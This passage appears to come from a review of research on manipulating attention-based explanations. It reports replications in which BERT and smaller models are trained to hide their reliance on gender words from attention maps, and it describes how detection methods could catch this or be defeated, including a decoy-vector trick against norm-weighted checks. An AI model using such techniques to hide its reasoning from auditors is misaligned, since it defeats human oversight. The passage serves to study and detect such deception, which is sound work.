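Pruthi and colleagues trained each model once for ten passes through the data, then picked a checkpoint by hand. They used a development set, separate from the training and test texts, to find the checkpoint with the lowest attention mass among those within 2% of the original accuracy. Habacker and colleagues initially thought that Pruthi and colleagues chose a checkpoint after every pass and continued training from it.

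The rule is designed to select a slightly less accurate checkpoint if it hides the words better, and a developer would probably make much the same choice.

The manipulation needed little effort beyond this. The original researchers told Habacker and colleagues that they had not tuned the training settings, because conventional values worked. In the replication, BERT took about three hours on the occupation task for each random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training), using one graphics processor.

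### Results for the classifiers

The table gives test accuracy and attention mass on the listed words, both in per cent. The embedding model applies attention directly to the word embeddings, while the BiLSTM first passes them through a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions. For BERT, "mean" and "worst head" refer both to the penalty used and to how the mass is measured.

| Model | λ | Gender identification | Occupation | Reference letter | Film review |
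|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0 | 100 / 99.2 | 96.3 / 51.4 | 77.5 / 2.3 | 70.7 / 48.4 |
| Embedding | 0.1 | 99.4 / 3.4 | 96.2 / 4.6 | 76.8 / 0.5 | 67.9 / 36.4 |
| Embedding | 1 | 99.2 / 0.8 | 96.2 / 1.3 | 76.9 / 0.1 | 48.4 / 8.7 |
| BiLSTM | 0 | 100 / 96.8 | 96.4 / 50.3 | 77.5 / 4.9 | 76.9 / 77.7 |
| BiLSTM | 0.1 | 100 / <0.000001 | 96.4 / 0.08 | 76.9 / 3.9 | 60.6 / 0.04 |
| BiLSTM | 1 | 100 / <0.000001 | 96.7 / <0.01 | 74.2 / <0.01 | 61.0 / 0.07 |
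| BERT, mean | 0 | 100 / 80.8 | 97.2 / 13.9 | 74.7 / 2.6 | 90.8 / 59.0 |
| BERT, mean | 0.1 | 99.9 / <0.001 | 97.2 / 0.01 | 76.2 / <0.1 | 90.9 / <0.01 |
| BERT, mean | 1 | 99.9 / <0.001 | 97.2 / <0.001 | 75.2 / <0.01 | 90.6 / <0.001 |
| BERT, worst head | 0 | 100 / 99.7 | 97.2 / 99.7 | 74.7 / 28.9 | 90.8 / 96.2 |
| BERT, worst head | 0.1 | 99.9 / <0.001 | 97.1 / <0.001 | 76.7 / 0.6 | 90.7 / <0.01 |
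| BERT, worst head | 1 | 99.8 / <0.0001 | 97.4 / <0.001 | 75.9 / <0.01 | 90.2 / <0.001 |

On the occupation task, an unmanipulated BERT had one head with 99.7% of its attention on gender words. With the worst-head penalty, the highest share in any head fell below 0.001%, and accuracy stayed near 97%. In the "Ms. practices medicine" example, the raw score for "Ms." would have to fall from 2 to about −10 to give a weight that small, if the other two scores stayed the same.

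Gender words make up 6.5% of the tokens in the occupation task, so perfectly even attention would give them 6.5% of its mass. The ordinary embedding model gave them eight times that, and the penalised one gave them less than an even share at $\lambda = 0.1$. In the reference letters, the ranks and percentiles make up 1.6% of the tokens, and the ordinary embedding model gave them only 2.3% of its attention. The penalty had little attention to remove there, because the ordinary attention map already understated these words, which raised the model's accuracy by 3.3 points.

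Pruthi and colleagues found that the penalty reduces accuracy little or not at all, and they name the film reviews as the only exception. The BiLSTM on reference letters looks like a second one. At $\lambda = 0.1$ it kept its accuracy, but its attention to the penalized words fell only from 4.9% to 3.9%. At $\lambda = 1$ that attention disappeared, but so did the entire gain in accuracy from the ranks.

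### Five runs per classifier

Pruthi and colleagues do not report how many training runs each of these figures is based on. Habacker and colleagues trained every classifier with five random seeds and averaged the results. For BERT, they used both the original code and their own implementation. The table compares accuracy and worst-head attention mass, in per cent.

| Task | λ | Original result | Replication, original code | Replication, own code |
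|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 0 | 97.2 / 99.7 | 97.1 / 65.5 | 97.2 / 66.9 |
| Occupation | 0.1 | 97.1 / <0.001 | 97.1 / 0.007 | 97.0 / 0.003 |
| Occupation | 1 | 97.4 / <0.001 | 97.2 / 0.0008 | 97.0 / 0.001 |
| Gender identification | 0 | 100 / 99.7 | 99.9 / 99.8 | 99.9 / 93.7 |
| Gender identification | 0.1 | 99.9 / <0.001 | 99.9 / 0.003 | 99.8 / 0.006 |
| Gender identification | 1 | 99.8 / <0.0001 | 99.9 / 0.0005 | 99.9 / 0.001 |
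| Film review | 0 | 90.8 / 96.2 | 91.8 / 67.4 | 91.1 / 93.9 |
| Film review | 0.1 | 90.7 / <0.01 | 91.9 / 0.04 | 89.8 / 0.007 |
| Film review | 1 | 90.2 / <0.001 | 91.8 / 0.003 | 86.0 / 0.0007 |

The main result held on the occupation and gender tasks with both implementations. The attention left on the chosen words was often somewhat higher than in the original, but still far too low to see on an attention map. The smaller models also behaved much as they did in the original. On occupations, the embedding model's attention to the chosen words fell from 56.4% to 1.5% at $\lambda = 1$, and the BiLSTM's fell from 44.1% to 0.015%. Neither model lost more than half a point of accuracy.

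On the film reviews, Habacker and colleagues' own version of BERT lost about five points of accuracy at $\lambda = 1$ with the worst-head penalty and nearly six with the mean penalty. They suspect that small differences in training settings caused the drop, because the original code produced no such loss, but they did not confirm this.

The original and the replication differ most on models trained without any penalty. On occupations, the head that attended most to gender words gave them 99.7% of its attention in the original and 65.5% on average in the replication, although the code was the same and accuracy was almost identical. Habacker and colleagues suggest that these values are more sensitive to chance in training. An auditor therefore can't say how much attention a BERT trained without the penalty should give to gender words, even if she knows the task and has the training data.

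### Results for copying and translation

Pruthi and colleagues also tested the penalty on models that produce a sequence of words. A recurrent encoder reads the input, and a recurrent decoder writes the output one token at a time, using attention over the encoder's vectors at each step. People often read these attention maps as alignments that show which input word produced which output word.

In three artificial tasks, the model copies a sequence, reverses it, or swaps the two tokens in each successive pair. Each task has 100,000 random training sequences of up to 32 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000. At each step, the impermissible token is the one input token that determines the current output token. The fourth task is to translate image descriptions from English to German. The translation data have no exact word alignment, so Pruthi and colleagues used a program called Fast Align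 to estimate which English words correspond to each German word, and made those English words impermissible.

The table gives averages over five runs. Performance is the percentage of correct tokens for the artificial tasks and BLEU for translation. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The second figure is again the attention mass in per cent.

| Attention | λ | Reversing | Copying | Swapping pairs | Translation |
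|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 100 / 94.1 | 99.9 / 98.8 | 100 / 94.5 | 24.4 / 20.6 |
| Penalised | 0.1 | 100 / 27.6 | 100 / 27.3 | 99.9 / 24.4 | 23.7 / 7.0 |
| Penalised | 1 | 99.8 / 0.01 | 92.9 / 0.02 | 99.8 / 0.03 | 20.6 / 1.1 |
| Even weights | – | 88.1 / 4.7 | 93.8 / 5.2 | 97.8 / 5.2 | 18.5 / 5.9 |
| No attention | – | 84.1 / 0 | 84.1 / 0 | 96.4 / 0 | 14.9 / 0 |

The artificial tasks are in one way the best evidence that the penalty hides real reliance, because they rule out proxies, which might explain the results in the occupation task. The sequences are random, so no other input token helps predict the right answer, and a model that ignored the impermissible token would be right about once in a thousand times. At $\lambda = 1$, the reversing model was right 99.8% of the time with 0.01% of its attention at that token's position.

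The copying result of 92.9% may overstate how much the training hurts performance. It is the average of five runs with a standard deviation of 10.5 points, so some must have gone much worse than others. When Habacker and colleagues repeated the runs with the same seeds, they got an average of 99.9% with almost no variation.

The penalty does seem to reduce translation quality at $\lambda = 1$. BLEU fell from 24.4 to 20.6 in the original and from 24.9 to 21.1 in the replication. A model without attention scored 14.9, so the penalty removed about 40% of the benefit of attention. At $\lambda = 0.1$, BLEU fell by only 0.7 points, less than the standard deviation between runs, and the attention on the aligned words was close to what equal weights would give.

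That milder setting was less reliable in the replication. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the translation model still gave the aligned words 16.8% of its attention, compared with 7.0% in the original. Habacker and colleagues report this as the only sequence result clearly weaker than the original. In the artificial tasks, the attention left on the chosen words at this setting varied greatly between runs. For swapping pairs, it averaged 24.4% in the original, with a standard deviation of 22.6 points. A developer who used this setting might need several attempts to get a convincing attention map.

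### Why the smaller models fail on film reviews

In the film review task, the penalty applies to attention on everything except the irrelevant distractor sentence. BERT kept its accuracy of about 90% in the original experiment, but the smaller models lost accuracy. At $\lambda = 1$, the embedding model fell from 70.7% to 48.4%, the same as when the review was missing. Its attention map showed little attention on the review, and the model did make little use of it. The BiLSTM fell from 76.9% to 61.0%, which is still better than guessing, so some information from the review still reached its output.

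Pruthi and colleagues speculate that the two models have too few parameters to keep their accuracy while reducing their attention to the chosen words. BERT has 109 million parameters, while the smaller models have between 2.7 and 6.6 million, depending on the dataset. Habacker and colleagues tested the idea by enlarging the embeddings from 128 numbers to 256 and 512. The table gives the models' average accuracy in per cent.

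| Model | λ | 128 numbers | 256 numbers | 512 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0 | 68.1 | 69.1 | 68.1 |
| Embedding | 1 | 51.8 | 51.0 | 51.8 |
| BiLSTM | 0 | 76.4 | 76.0 | 76.2 |
| BiLSTM | 1 | 64.9 | 62.1 | 57.3 |

Larger embeddings did not help the embedding model, and they seem to have made the penalised BiLSTM worse. This is good evidence against embedding size as the cause. It does not rule out overall model size, because Habacker and colleagues did not add layers, and BERT also had the advantage of pre-training on large amounts of text.

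Their explanation is that the list of impermissible words is too complete. In the occupation task, a penalised model can use proxies such as the name "Mark", but the distractor contains no proxy for the reviewer's opinion. Wiegreffe and Pinter's results are consistent with this. Their small recurrent model, trained on the same collection of film reviews without distractors, changed its attention substantially with almost no loss in performance, since it could move attention from one review word to another.

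This explanation is incomplete, though, because BERT had the same list and the same useless distractor. BERT may have an advantage because the CLS token can gather information from the review in the unpenalised lower layers, whereas all the information in the embedding model has to pass through the penalised weights.

Switching to proxies probably doesn't fully explain why the penalty succeeds on the other tasks either. If the models had switched, low attention mass on gender words would correctly indicate that they no longer used those words. That is conceivable for occupations, but very unlikely for gender identification, where the penalised models stayed above 99% accuracy.

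Habacker and colleagues propose listing only the most strongly positive and negative words of each review, which could help settle the question. If the small models then kept their accuracy, the completeness of the original list would be the more likely cause of the failure. But the remaining words also carry some sentiment, so high accuracy would no longer prove that the models were using the listed words.

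## How a model uses words it barely attends to

On gender identification, the penalised BiLSTM stayed fully accurate with almost no attention on the pronouns, while a BiLSTM retrained without the pronouns reached only 63.3%. Information from the pronouns must therefore reach the output some other way. Pruthi and colleagues found in their models that vectors at neighbouring positions can carry a word's information past the attention step, and that a longer vector can make up for a smaller attention weight. In BERT, the information can probably also travel through the lower layers, which the penalty does not cover.

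### Mixing before the attention step

Before applying attention, the BiLSTM computes a vector at each position from the word there and the words it has already read. In "Ms. practices medicine", the vector at "practices" can therefore contain information about the title "Ms.". Attention on "practices" then passes the gender to the classifier, while the attention map highlights a word that doesn't itself indicate gender.

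Pruthi and colleagues trained models to hide their reliance on pronouns, then set the attention weights on the pronouns to exactly zero. The BiLSTM still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly. Since the pronouns define the labels, information about them must have reached the classifier through the vectors at other positions.

The accuracy of the embedding model, which does not mix words before attention, fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. Before the change, the model was more than 99% accurate with at most 3.4% of its attention on the pronouns, so that small share carried nearly all the useful information. The drop is more direct evidence that the model relied on the pronouns than unchanged accuracy is. It also rules out that the model had switched to proxies, at least on this task.

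An auditor with the model's weights could repeat the experiment, but an unchanged output would be ambiguous. The word may be irrelevant, or its information may have spread to other positions. A swap test avoids this ambiguity because it changes the word before the model mixes information across positions.

### Longer vectors

On the occupation task, the stronger penalty reduced the embedding model's attention on gender words from 51.4% to 1.3%. For those words to contribute as much as before, each unit of attention weight must contribute about 40 times as much (51.4 / 1.3).

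Even this would not restore the original balance, because the other words' share of attention doubled from 48.6% to 98.7%. Restoring it would take a factor of about 80 if the other words' vectors stayed the same. A smaller factor can be enough, because the model's output only has to stay on the right side of the boundary between the two classes, and training can also change the classifier's coefficients.

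Pruthi and colleagues tracked the lengths of the vectors during training on gender identification. The pronouns' vectors grew considerably longer in the embedding model but not in the BiLSTM, presumably because the BiLSTM could already pass the pronouns' information to neighbouring positions.

A word with a long embedding vector can still get a low attention weight. In the embedding model, a word's raw attention score is the dot product of its embedding with a learned query vector. The word's effect on the answer depends on the dot product of the same embedding with the classifier's coefficients. The embedding has 128 numbers, so training can lengthen it in 127 independent directions without changing the attention score.

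The following invented example uses vectors of two numbers. The first is the raw attention score, and the second is evidence for "surgeon" if positive and for "physician" if negative.

| Word | Vector before | Weight | Contribution | Vector after | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. | (2, −2) | 0.665 | −1.33 | (−3, −80) | 0.013 | −1.06 |
| practices | (0, 0) | 0.090 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0.265 | 0 |
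| medicine | (1, 1) | 0.245 | 0.24 | (1, 1) | 0.721 | 0.72 |
| Total | | | −1.09 | | | −0.34 |

The classifier answers "physician" because of "Ms." both before and after the manipulation, but afterward that word receives only 1.3% of the attention. It is even easier for a transformer to rely on a word with little attention, because keys and values are computed with separate learned matrices. The same word can have a key that matches the query poorly and a large value vector.

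### The lower layers of BERT

Longer vectors are unlikely to be the whole explanation for BERT. On the occupation task, the highest share of attention that any last-layer head gave to gender words fell from 99.7% to less than 0.001%. To compensate, the vectors would have to contribute about 100,000 times as much per unit of weight.

Mixing between words cannot explain the result either, because Pruthi and colleagues prevented it with a restricted self-attention mask. The mask is a table of zeros and ones by which they multiplied the attention weights in every layer. For the short example, with "Ms." on the list of impermissible tokens, it allows the following attention:

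| Position being updated | to CLS | to "Ms." | to "practices" | to "medicine" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLS | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ms. | no | yes | no | no |
| practices | no | no | yes | yes |
| medicine | no | no | yes | yes |

The vector at "medicine" cannot receive information from "Ms.", either directly or through CLS. But CLS can attend to "Ms." in all twelve layers, and the penalty applies only in the last.

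In the first layer, CLS can attend strongly to "Ms." and absorb its information. BERT adds the input of each attention step to its output (a residual connection), so CLS can keep this information and collect more in the next ten layers. In the last layer, the penalty pushes the weight on "Ms." almost to zero. By then the vector at CLS may already contain the gender, and the residual connection carries it towards the classifier.

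This path is an inference from the architecture. Pruthi and colleagues do not describe it or test whether BERT uses it. An experiment could settle the question by setting CLS's attention on the listed words to zero, first in the last layer only and then in all twelve. If accuracy held after the first change but fell after the second, the lower layers must have supplied the information, because with the mask in place, the second change would close every path from those words to the output.

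An ordinary BERT has no such mask, so if a developer trained one with the penalty, CLS could still get gender information directly from the gendered words in the lower layers, or indirectly from other words whose representations already contained it.

### Different routes from different random seeds

Pruthi and colleagues also compared manipulated models that differed only in their random seed, on copying, reversing and pair-swapping tasks. In some models, attention fell one or two positions away from the token that determined the output. The encoder is recurrent, so the vectors at those nearby positions could also contain information about that token.

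In other models, all the attention went to the first position. The encoder reads the sequence in both directions, so its right-to-left pass has read every token by the time it reaches the first one. These models resembled a model without attention but performed better. In preliminary experiments, a few outperformed that baseline even after the researchers switched off attention, which suggests that attention helped during training although the trained models no longer needed it.

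The researchers show this variation only for models that produce sequences. If it also occurs in classifiers, an auditor who works out how one manipulated model hides a word can't assume that another model hides it the same way, even if both were trained with the same code and data.

### Including the length of the vectors

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, propose plotting the length of what each word adds to the sum, instead of its weight alone. They write the output of an attention head at position $i$ as

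$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$$

where $f(x_j)$ is the value vector of token $j$ after the head's output matrix has transformed it. Their measure is the length $\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\|$. This is norm-weighted attention, after "norm", the mathematical term for length.

*Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives the example of an attention weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20. The product is 2.0, twice what a vector of length 1 would contribute if it had all the attention. Conversely, *One Token Is Enough* (2026) explains that a model can leave its internal state almost unchanged by placing much of its attention on tokens with very short value vectors.

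Kobayashi and colleagues found this pattern in BERT. The separator token, which marks the end of a passage, received very large attention weights but contributed little, because its vectors tended to be shortest where its weights were largest (a rank correlation of −0.69). Their measure, norm-weighted attention, also improved word alignments in a German-to-English translation model. With the best layer for each measure, its alignment error rate was 25.0%, compared with 29.8% for attention weights alone.

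In the invented example, norm-weighted attention would expose the manipulation. The lengths after weighting are 1.06 for "Ms." and 1.02 for "medicine", so "Ms." would get about 51% of the total instead of 1.3%. The measure would not help with the BiLSTM, where the information about "Ms." is in the vectors of other words. It also would not help with BERT if the auditor applied it only to the last layer and CLS had collected the gender information in an earlier one.

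A developer who expected this check could also defeat it by lengthening the vectors of harmless words in a direction that affects neither the attention scores nor the classifier. For example, if the vector for "medicine" had a third number of 50, its weighted length would be about 36, and the share of "Ms." would drop to 3% without changing the answer.

### Following words through the layers

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers. It averages the heads in each layer into one matrix $A^{\ell}$, mixes this equally with the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the results:

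$$\hat{A}^{\ell} = 0.5\,A^{\ell} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{L} \cdots \hat{A}^{2}\hat{A}^{1}$$

In an example model with two layers and the restricted mask, the input is the tokens CLS, "Ms." and "medicine". In the first layer, CLS gives them 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 of its attention. In the second, which the penalty covers, it gives them 0.6, 0 and 0.4. Rollout averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix, so the two CLS rows become (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.8, 0, 0.2). The rollout score for "Ms." is then 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, although CLS gives it no attention in the last layer.

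In a deeper model, the equal mixing can make rollout miss the same path. Suppose CLS takes up 30% of "Ms." in BERT's first layer and gives itself no attention in the other eleven. Rollout halves the share in each of those layers, which leaves 0.015%. If the residual connection preserved 90% of the vector in each layer instead, 9.4% would remain. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, cite experiments in which BERT preserved each token's own vector far more than it mixed in other tokens' vectors, so the equal split probably understates what CLS retains.

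Rollout also leaves out vector lengths, so it would not reveal the manipulation in the embedding model. Its results on ordinary models are uneven. Abnar and Zuidema trained a small transformer to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural, then replaced each input token in turn with an unknown-word token. The resulting changes in output had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the last layer's attention and 0.71 with rollout. For a DistilBERT model (a smaller relative of BERT) trained on film reviews, they compared the scores with gradients instead, and the correlations were 0.09 for the last layer's attention and 0.13 for rollout.

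Later methods are designed to correct these faults. GlobEnc, for example, replaces attention weights with vector lengths and estimates the strength of the residual connections from the model before applying rollout. On film reviews, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.77 with gradient saliency, compared with −0.24 for ordinary rollout. But this agreement supports GlobEnc only if the gradients are trustworthy, and a developer can manipulate those as well.

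Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, object that a vector's length doesn't reflect its direction and can be dominated by a few unusually large numbers. Their method, ALTI, instead gives a word more credit the closer its contribution is to the whole output of the attention block. Like rollout, it combines layers using one number for each pair of tokens.

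DecompX, by Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), keeps the vectors themselves. It splits the vector at every position into one part for each input token and passes the parts separately through all the layers and the classifier. The final parts are scores for and against each class, and they add up to the model's actual class score:

$$y_c = \sum_k y_{c \Leftarrow k}$$

The model's nonlinear functions do not split neatly into such parts. DecompX replaces each one with a straight line through the origin that gives the correct total for that input, so the division among words is partly a convention. To test DecompX against other methods, Modarressi and colleagues masked the tokens that each method ranked highest and measured the model's accuracy, averaged over different amounts of masking. On film reviews, accuracy fell to 40.8% with DecompX, 57.7% with ALTI, 64.5% with Integrated Gradients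 and 67.1% with GlobEnc. DecompX was therefore the best of these at finding words that BERT needed.

DecompX would also resist the decoy in the "medicine" vector, because the classifier gives that direction no weight. But its formula treats the attention weights as fixed numbers, so it can't credit a word for changing them. Suppose CLS has collected information from "Ms." that changes its query, so that in the next layer it attends to "family" instead of "surgical". DecompX would credit the effect to "family", although "Ms." caused the change.

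Value Zeroing, introduced in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), resembles the zeroing experiment on the BiLSTM. It sets one token's value vector to zero in a layer and measures how much the layer's outputs change, so it covers the whole transformer layer instead of attention alone. An auditor could use it to find the layers in which information from "Ms." reaches CLS, but she would still need to check whether that information affects the answer.

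### Untested on manipulated models

The table shows what each measure should reveal, judging by how it works.

| Measure | Mixing in a BiLSTM | Longer vectors | Collection in BERT's lower layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, last layer | no | no | no |
| Norm-weighted attention, last layer | no | yes, without decoys | no |
| Attention rollout | does not apply | no | sometimes |
| GlobEnc and ALTI | does not apply | probably, without decoys | probably |
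| DecompX | does not apply | yes | yes, except effects through attention weights |

These entries are predictions, because nobody appears to have published a test of these measures on a model trained to hide its use of certain words. The main evaluations used ordinary models. A test would be fairly easy to run, since Pruthi and colleagues released their code and each model takes only a few hours to train.

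There is also less evidence for generative models, which produce text one token at a time and let each position attend only to earlier ones. Abnar and Zuidema warn that this restriction biases rollout towards the start of the text unless the user corrects for it. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to such a model and tested how well it located the relevant text in a question-answering task. Rollout scored 23.1 in average precision, while the paper's own method, which alters attention and observes the output, scored 73.7. Modarressi and colleagues lacked the resources to test DecompX on GPT-2 or T5. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) extends ALTI to trace the score of a predicted next word back to the input, but keeps rollout's assumption that each layer combines the previous layer's vectors linearly. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026)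 cautions that "information flow" in a rollout analysis refers to the rollout calculation, not to the exact changes in the model's internal vectors.

Long prompts cause further errors even when nobody has manipulated the model. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) hid a short message containing a password in irrelevant text and asked a model to repeat the password. They measured how much of each method's total score fell on the message, the question and the opening instructions. For LLaMA-2-7B, the best existing method in their main comparison placed 21.2% there with 1,000 tokens of text and 6.6% with 4,000. Scoring all tokens equally would have placed 7.5% and 1.9% there. All the methods they charted, including rollout, deteriorated sharply beyond about 1,000 tokens. The test did not include GlobEnc, ALTI or DecompX.

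## What people infer from attention maps, and what the maps support

If a model gives "Ms." almost no attention, its attention map misleads an auditor only if she concludes that the title did not affect the model's output. Experiments can test whether people draw that conclusion. Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether an attention map ever justifies it, even when nobody has manipulated the model.

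### A study with three participants

Pruthi and colleagues showed three graduate students short biographies, each with a BiLSTM's prediction ("physician" or "surgeon") and a map of its attention. The students were proficient in English and did not know about the research. The researchers told them that the shaded words were thought to be responsible for the prediction and that darker shading meant more emphasis.

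The maps came from three models, all about 96% accurate. One had ordinary attention, one was trained with the penalty on gender words, and one was trained with the loss from *Attention is not not Explanation*, which pushes attention away from an ordinary model's map without targeting particular words. Participants saw 50 examples from each model, and the order of the three sets varied between participants. For each example, they answered whether they thought the person's gender had influenced the prediction. After each set, they rated from 1 to 4 how well the highlighted words captured the factors that drove the predictions.

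| Attention | Predictions where participants suspected gender | Average trust in the map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 3.00 |
| Trained with the penalty | 0% | 2.67 |
| Trained to differ from an ordinary map | 0% | 1.00 |

The maps of both manipulated models hid gender completely, but participants found only the penalised model's map believable. Pruthi and colleagues explain that the third model's loss tends to concentrate all the attention on a single uninformative word. The penalty removes attention only from the listed words, so words such as "medicine" remain highlighted.

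An average of 1.00 means that all three participants chose the lowest rating. They thought the highlighted words had nothing to do with the predictions, but this apparently did not make them suspicious of the model, since they did not suspect that gender played a role in any of the 50 examples.

In one example from Pruthi and colleagues, the model answers "physician" for the biography "Ms. X practices medicine and specializes in urological surgery". Since the biography mentions surgery, a reader could suspect from the text and the answer alone that the title "Ms." influenced the model. The study did not test whether people would suspect this without seeing a map.

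### What three participants can show

The participants agreed almost perfectly about which predictions to suspect (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.97, where 1 is complete agreement). They probably all answered "yes" whenever the map highlighted a gender word. The 150 answers for each model are therefore closer to three independent observations than to 150. If three out of three people are misled, we can be 95% confident only that more than about 37% of similar people would be misled, because 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 is about 0.05.

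The difference in trust, 3.00 versus 2.67, is even weaker evidence. The three ratings add up to 9 for the ordinary map and 8 for the penalised one, so one participant changing their rating by one point would account for it. Habacker and colleagues replicated the other experiments but not this study, because they judged that such a small sample would add nothing to the results.

The study had no model that ignored gender, so even with more participants it could not show whether people can tell such a model from one that hides its use of gender. The negative answer was also worded as having "no reason to suspect" an influence, so someone could choose it without believing that gender played no part.

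It is also unknown whether 66% was the right answer for the ordinary model, because nobody swapped the gender words to count how many of those 50 predictions depended on them. The BiLSTM retrained without gender words was still 93.3% accurate, so many of the predictions could have been the same without them. The ordinary map may therefore have led participants to suspect gender too often.

The study still demonstrates that the deception can work. The deception only required people to accept the instructions' description of the map, and many readers of a developer's report would be in the same position.

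### Wrong answers with persuasive explanations

A much larger study tested explanations written by a language model. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, recruited 205 people from a US university and Amazon's crowdsourcing site, Mechanical Turk. Each person saw 40 multiple-choice questions, each with an answer and a short explanation. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model, wrote all the explanations, following instructions about the kind of reasoning, evidence, tone and layout to use. The participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and reported what they based the rating on.

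Participants said they based their trust on the explanation in about 65% of cases. In those cases, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Fan and colleagues conclude that people trust adversarial explanations almost as much as honest ones.

That conclusion depends on leaving out the other 35% of cases. People who recognise a wrong answer are likely to say they relied on what they knew, which removes them from the comparison. When participants cited prior knowledge, average trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Across all cases, trust was about 0.37 points lower for wrong answers. This is still a small difference on a seven-point scale, given that every wrong answer could in principle have been checked.

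Question difficulty mattered more. On easy questions, trust averaged 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones. On hard questions, people trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones, by 0.20 points. The explanations that worked best for wrong answers tended to combine citations or statistics with a neutral tone, so they resembled what an expert would write.

Fan and colleagues had no condition without an explanation, so the study does not establish how much of the trust the explanations created. The task also differs from an audit. Prior knowledge of biology protected some participants by letting them reject wrong answers, but prior knowledge would be of little use to an auditor looking at a manipulated attention map. The prediction she sees is usually correct, and medical knowledge will not reveal that the model based it on "Ms.".

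Fan and colleagues cite earlier work by Lakkaraju and colleagues in which crafted explanations of conventional black-box models misled experts, so this kind of deception isn't limited to lay readers or to text written by language models.

### Comparing attention with other measures

The participants might have been justified in trusting an ordinary map. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this on models that nobody had trained to mislead. They reasoned that if attention faithfully explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing it should change the prediction.

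For the first property, they ranked the words of each text by attention and compared that ranking with two others, one based on gradients and one on leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when a word is removed. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order. Without ties, a value of 0.4 means that the rankings agree on 70% of pairs and disagree on 30%. The table gives averages for a selection of tasks, with a range where the average differs between classes.

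| Task | Gradients, BiLSTM | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Gradients, model that does not mix words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Type of anaemia from hospital notes | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| Questions that need two supporting facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

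Agreement was modest for the BiLSTM and much stronger for the model that does not mix words before the attention step. This fits the explanation that a BiLSTM's attention weight for a word applies to a vector that also contains information from other words.

On nearly all of Jain and Wallace's datasets, gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other considerably better than either did with the BiLSTM's attention. They do not treat gradients or leave-one-out scores as the truth, and they admit that a long text contains many irrelevant words whose arbitrary order can lower $\tau$. But this noise should have affected every comparison, including the one between gradients and leave-one-out scores.

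### Replacing the weights in a finished model

To test the second property, Jain and Wallace replaced the trained model's attention weights and kept the rest of the model fixed. They first shuffled each text's weights at random 100 times. In many texts where one word had a large share of the attention, shuffling barely changed the output.

They then searched for the most different set of weights that left the prediction almost the same. For a single alternative $\alpha'$ to the original weights $\hat{\alpha}$, the problem is

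$$\max_{\alpha'}\ \text{JSD}(\alpha', \hat{\alpha}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{TVD}\big(\hat{y}(\alpha'), \hat{y}(\hat{\alpha})\big) \le \varepsilon$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is a symmetric measure of the difference between two sets of weights. It is 0 if they are identical and reaches its maximum, about 0.69, if no word has weight in both. TVD again measures the difference between predictions, and $\varepsilon$ was 0.01 for classification. For many texts, the search found weights with a JSD close to the maximum.

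In one negative film review, the original map highlighted "waste". The search found an alternative that highlighted "was", and the model's output was 0.01 with either map. Jain and Wallace argue that a person shown the first map would wrongly conclude that "waste" was responsible for the prediction.

Hospital notes of patients with diabetes were an exception. Changing the attention on these notes changed the prediction, probably because a few words in them are strong evidence of the disease. Attention may therefore be more informative when a prediction depends on a few words, which is also when an auditor would most want to use it.

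Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set a lower standard by testing only whether attention correctly ranks the importance of the vectors that enter the attention step, not of the original words. They set chosen weights to zero in trained classifiers, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the decision changed. Rescaling matters because the weighted sum would otherwise shrink towards zero, which never happened in training.

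Removing the item with the most attention usually affected the output more than removing a random one, but it rarely changed the decision. Serrano and Smith suggest that this is partly because several sentences in a document can each be enough to identify its topic.

They therefore also removed items in ranked order, from the top, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared the attention ranking with a random one and with a ranking by the gradient of the decision score with respect to each attention weight. Attention often did better than the random ranking, but in every model that mixed words before the attention step, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the reverse. In models that did not mix words, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

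The test favours gradients in one respect, because the gradient ranking puts the items that support the decision first. An attention weight has no sign, so a word can receive a large weight even though it counts against the decision, and removing that word strengthens the decision and delays the change. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that attention might still identify influential items if influence on any class counted. An auditor who wants to know whether "Ms." mattered at all would accept that looser definition.

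### The reply to Jain and Wallace

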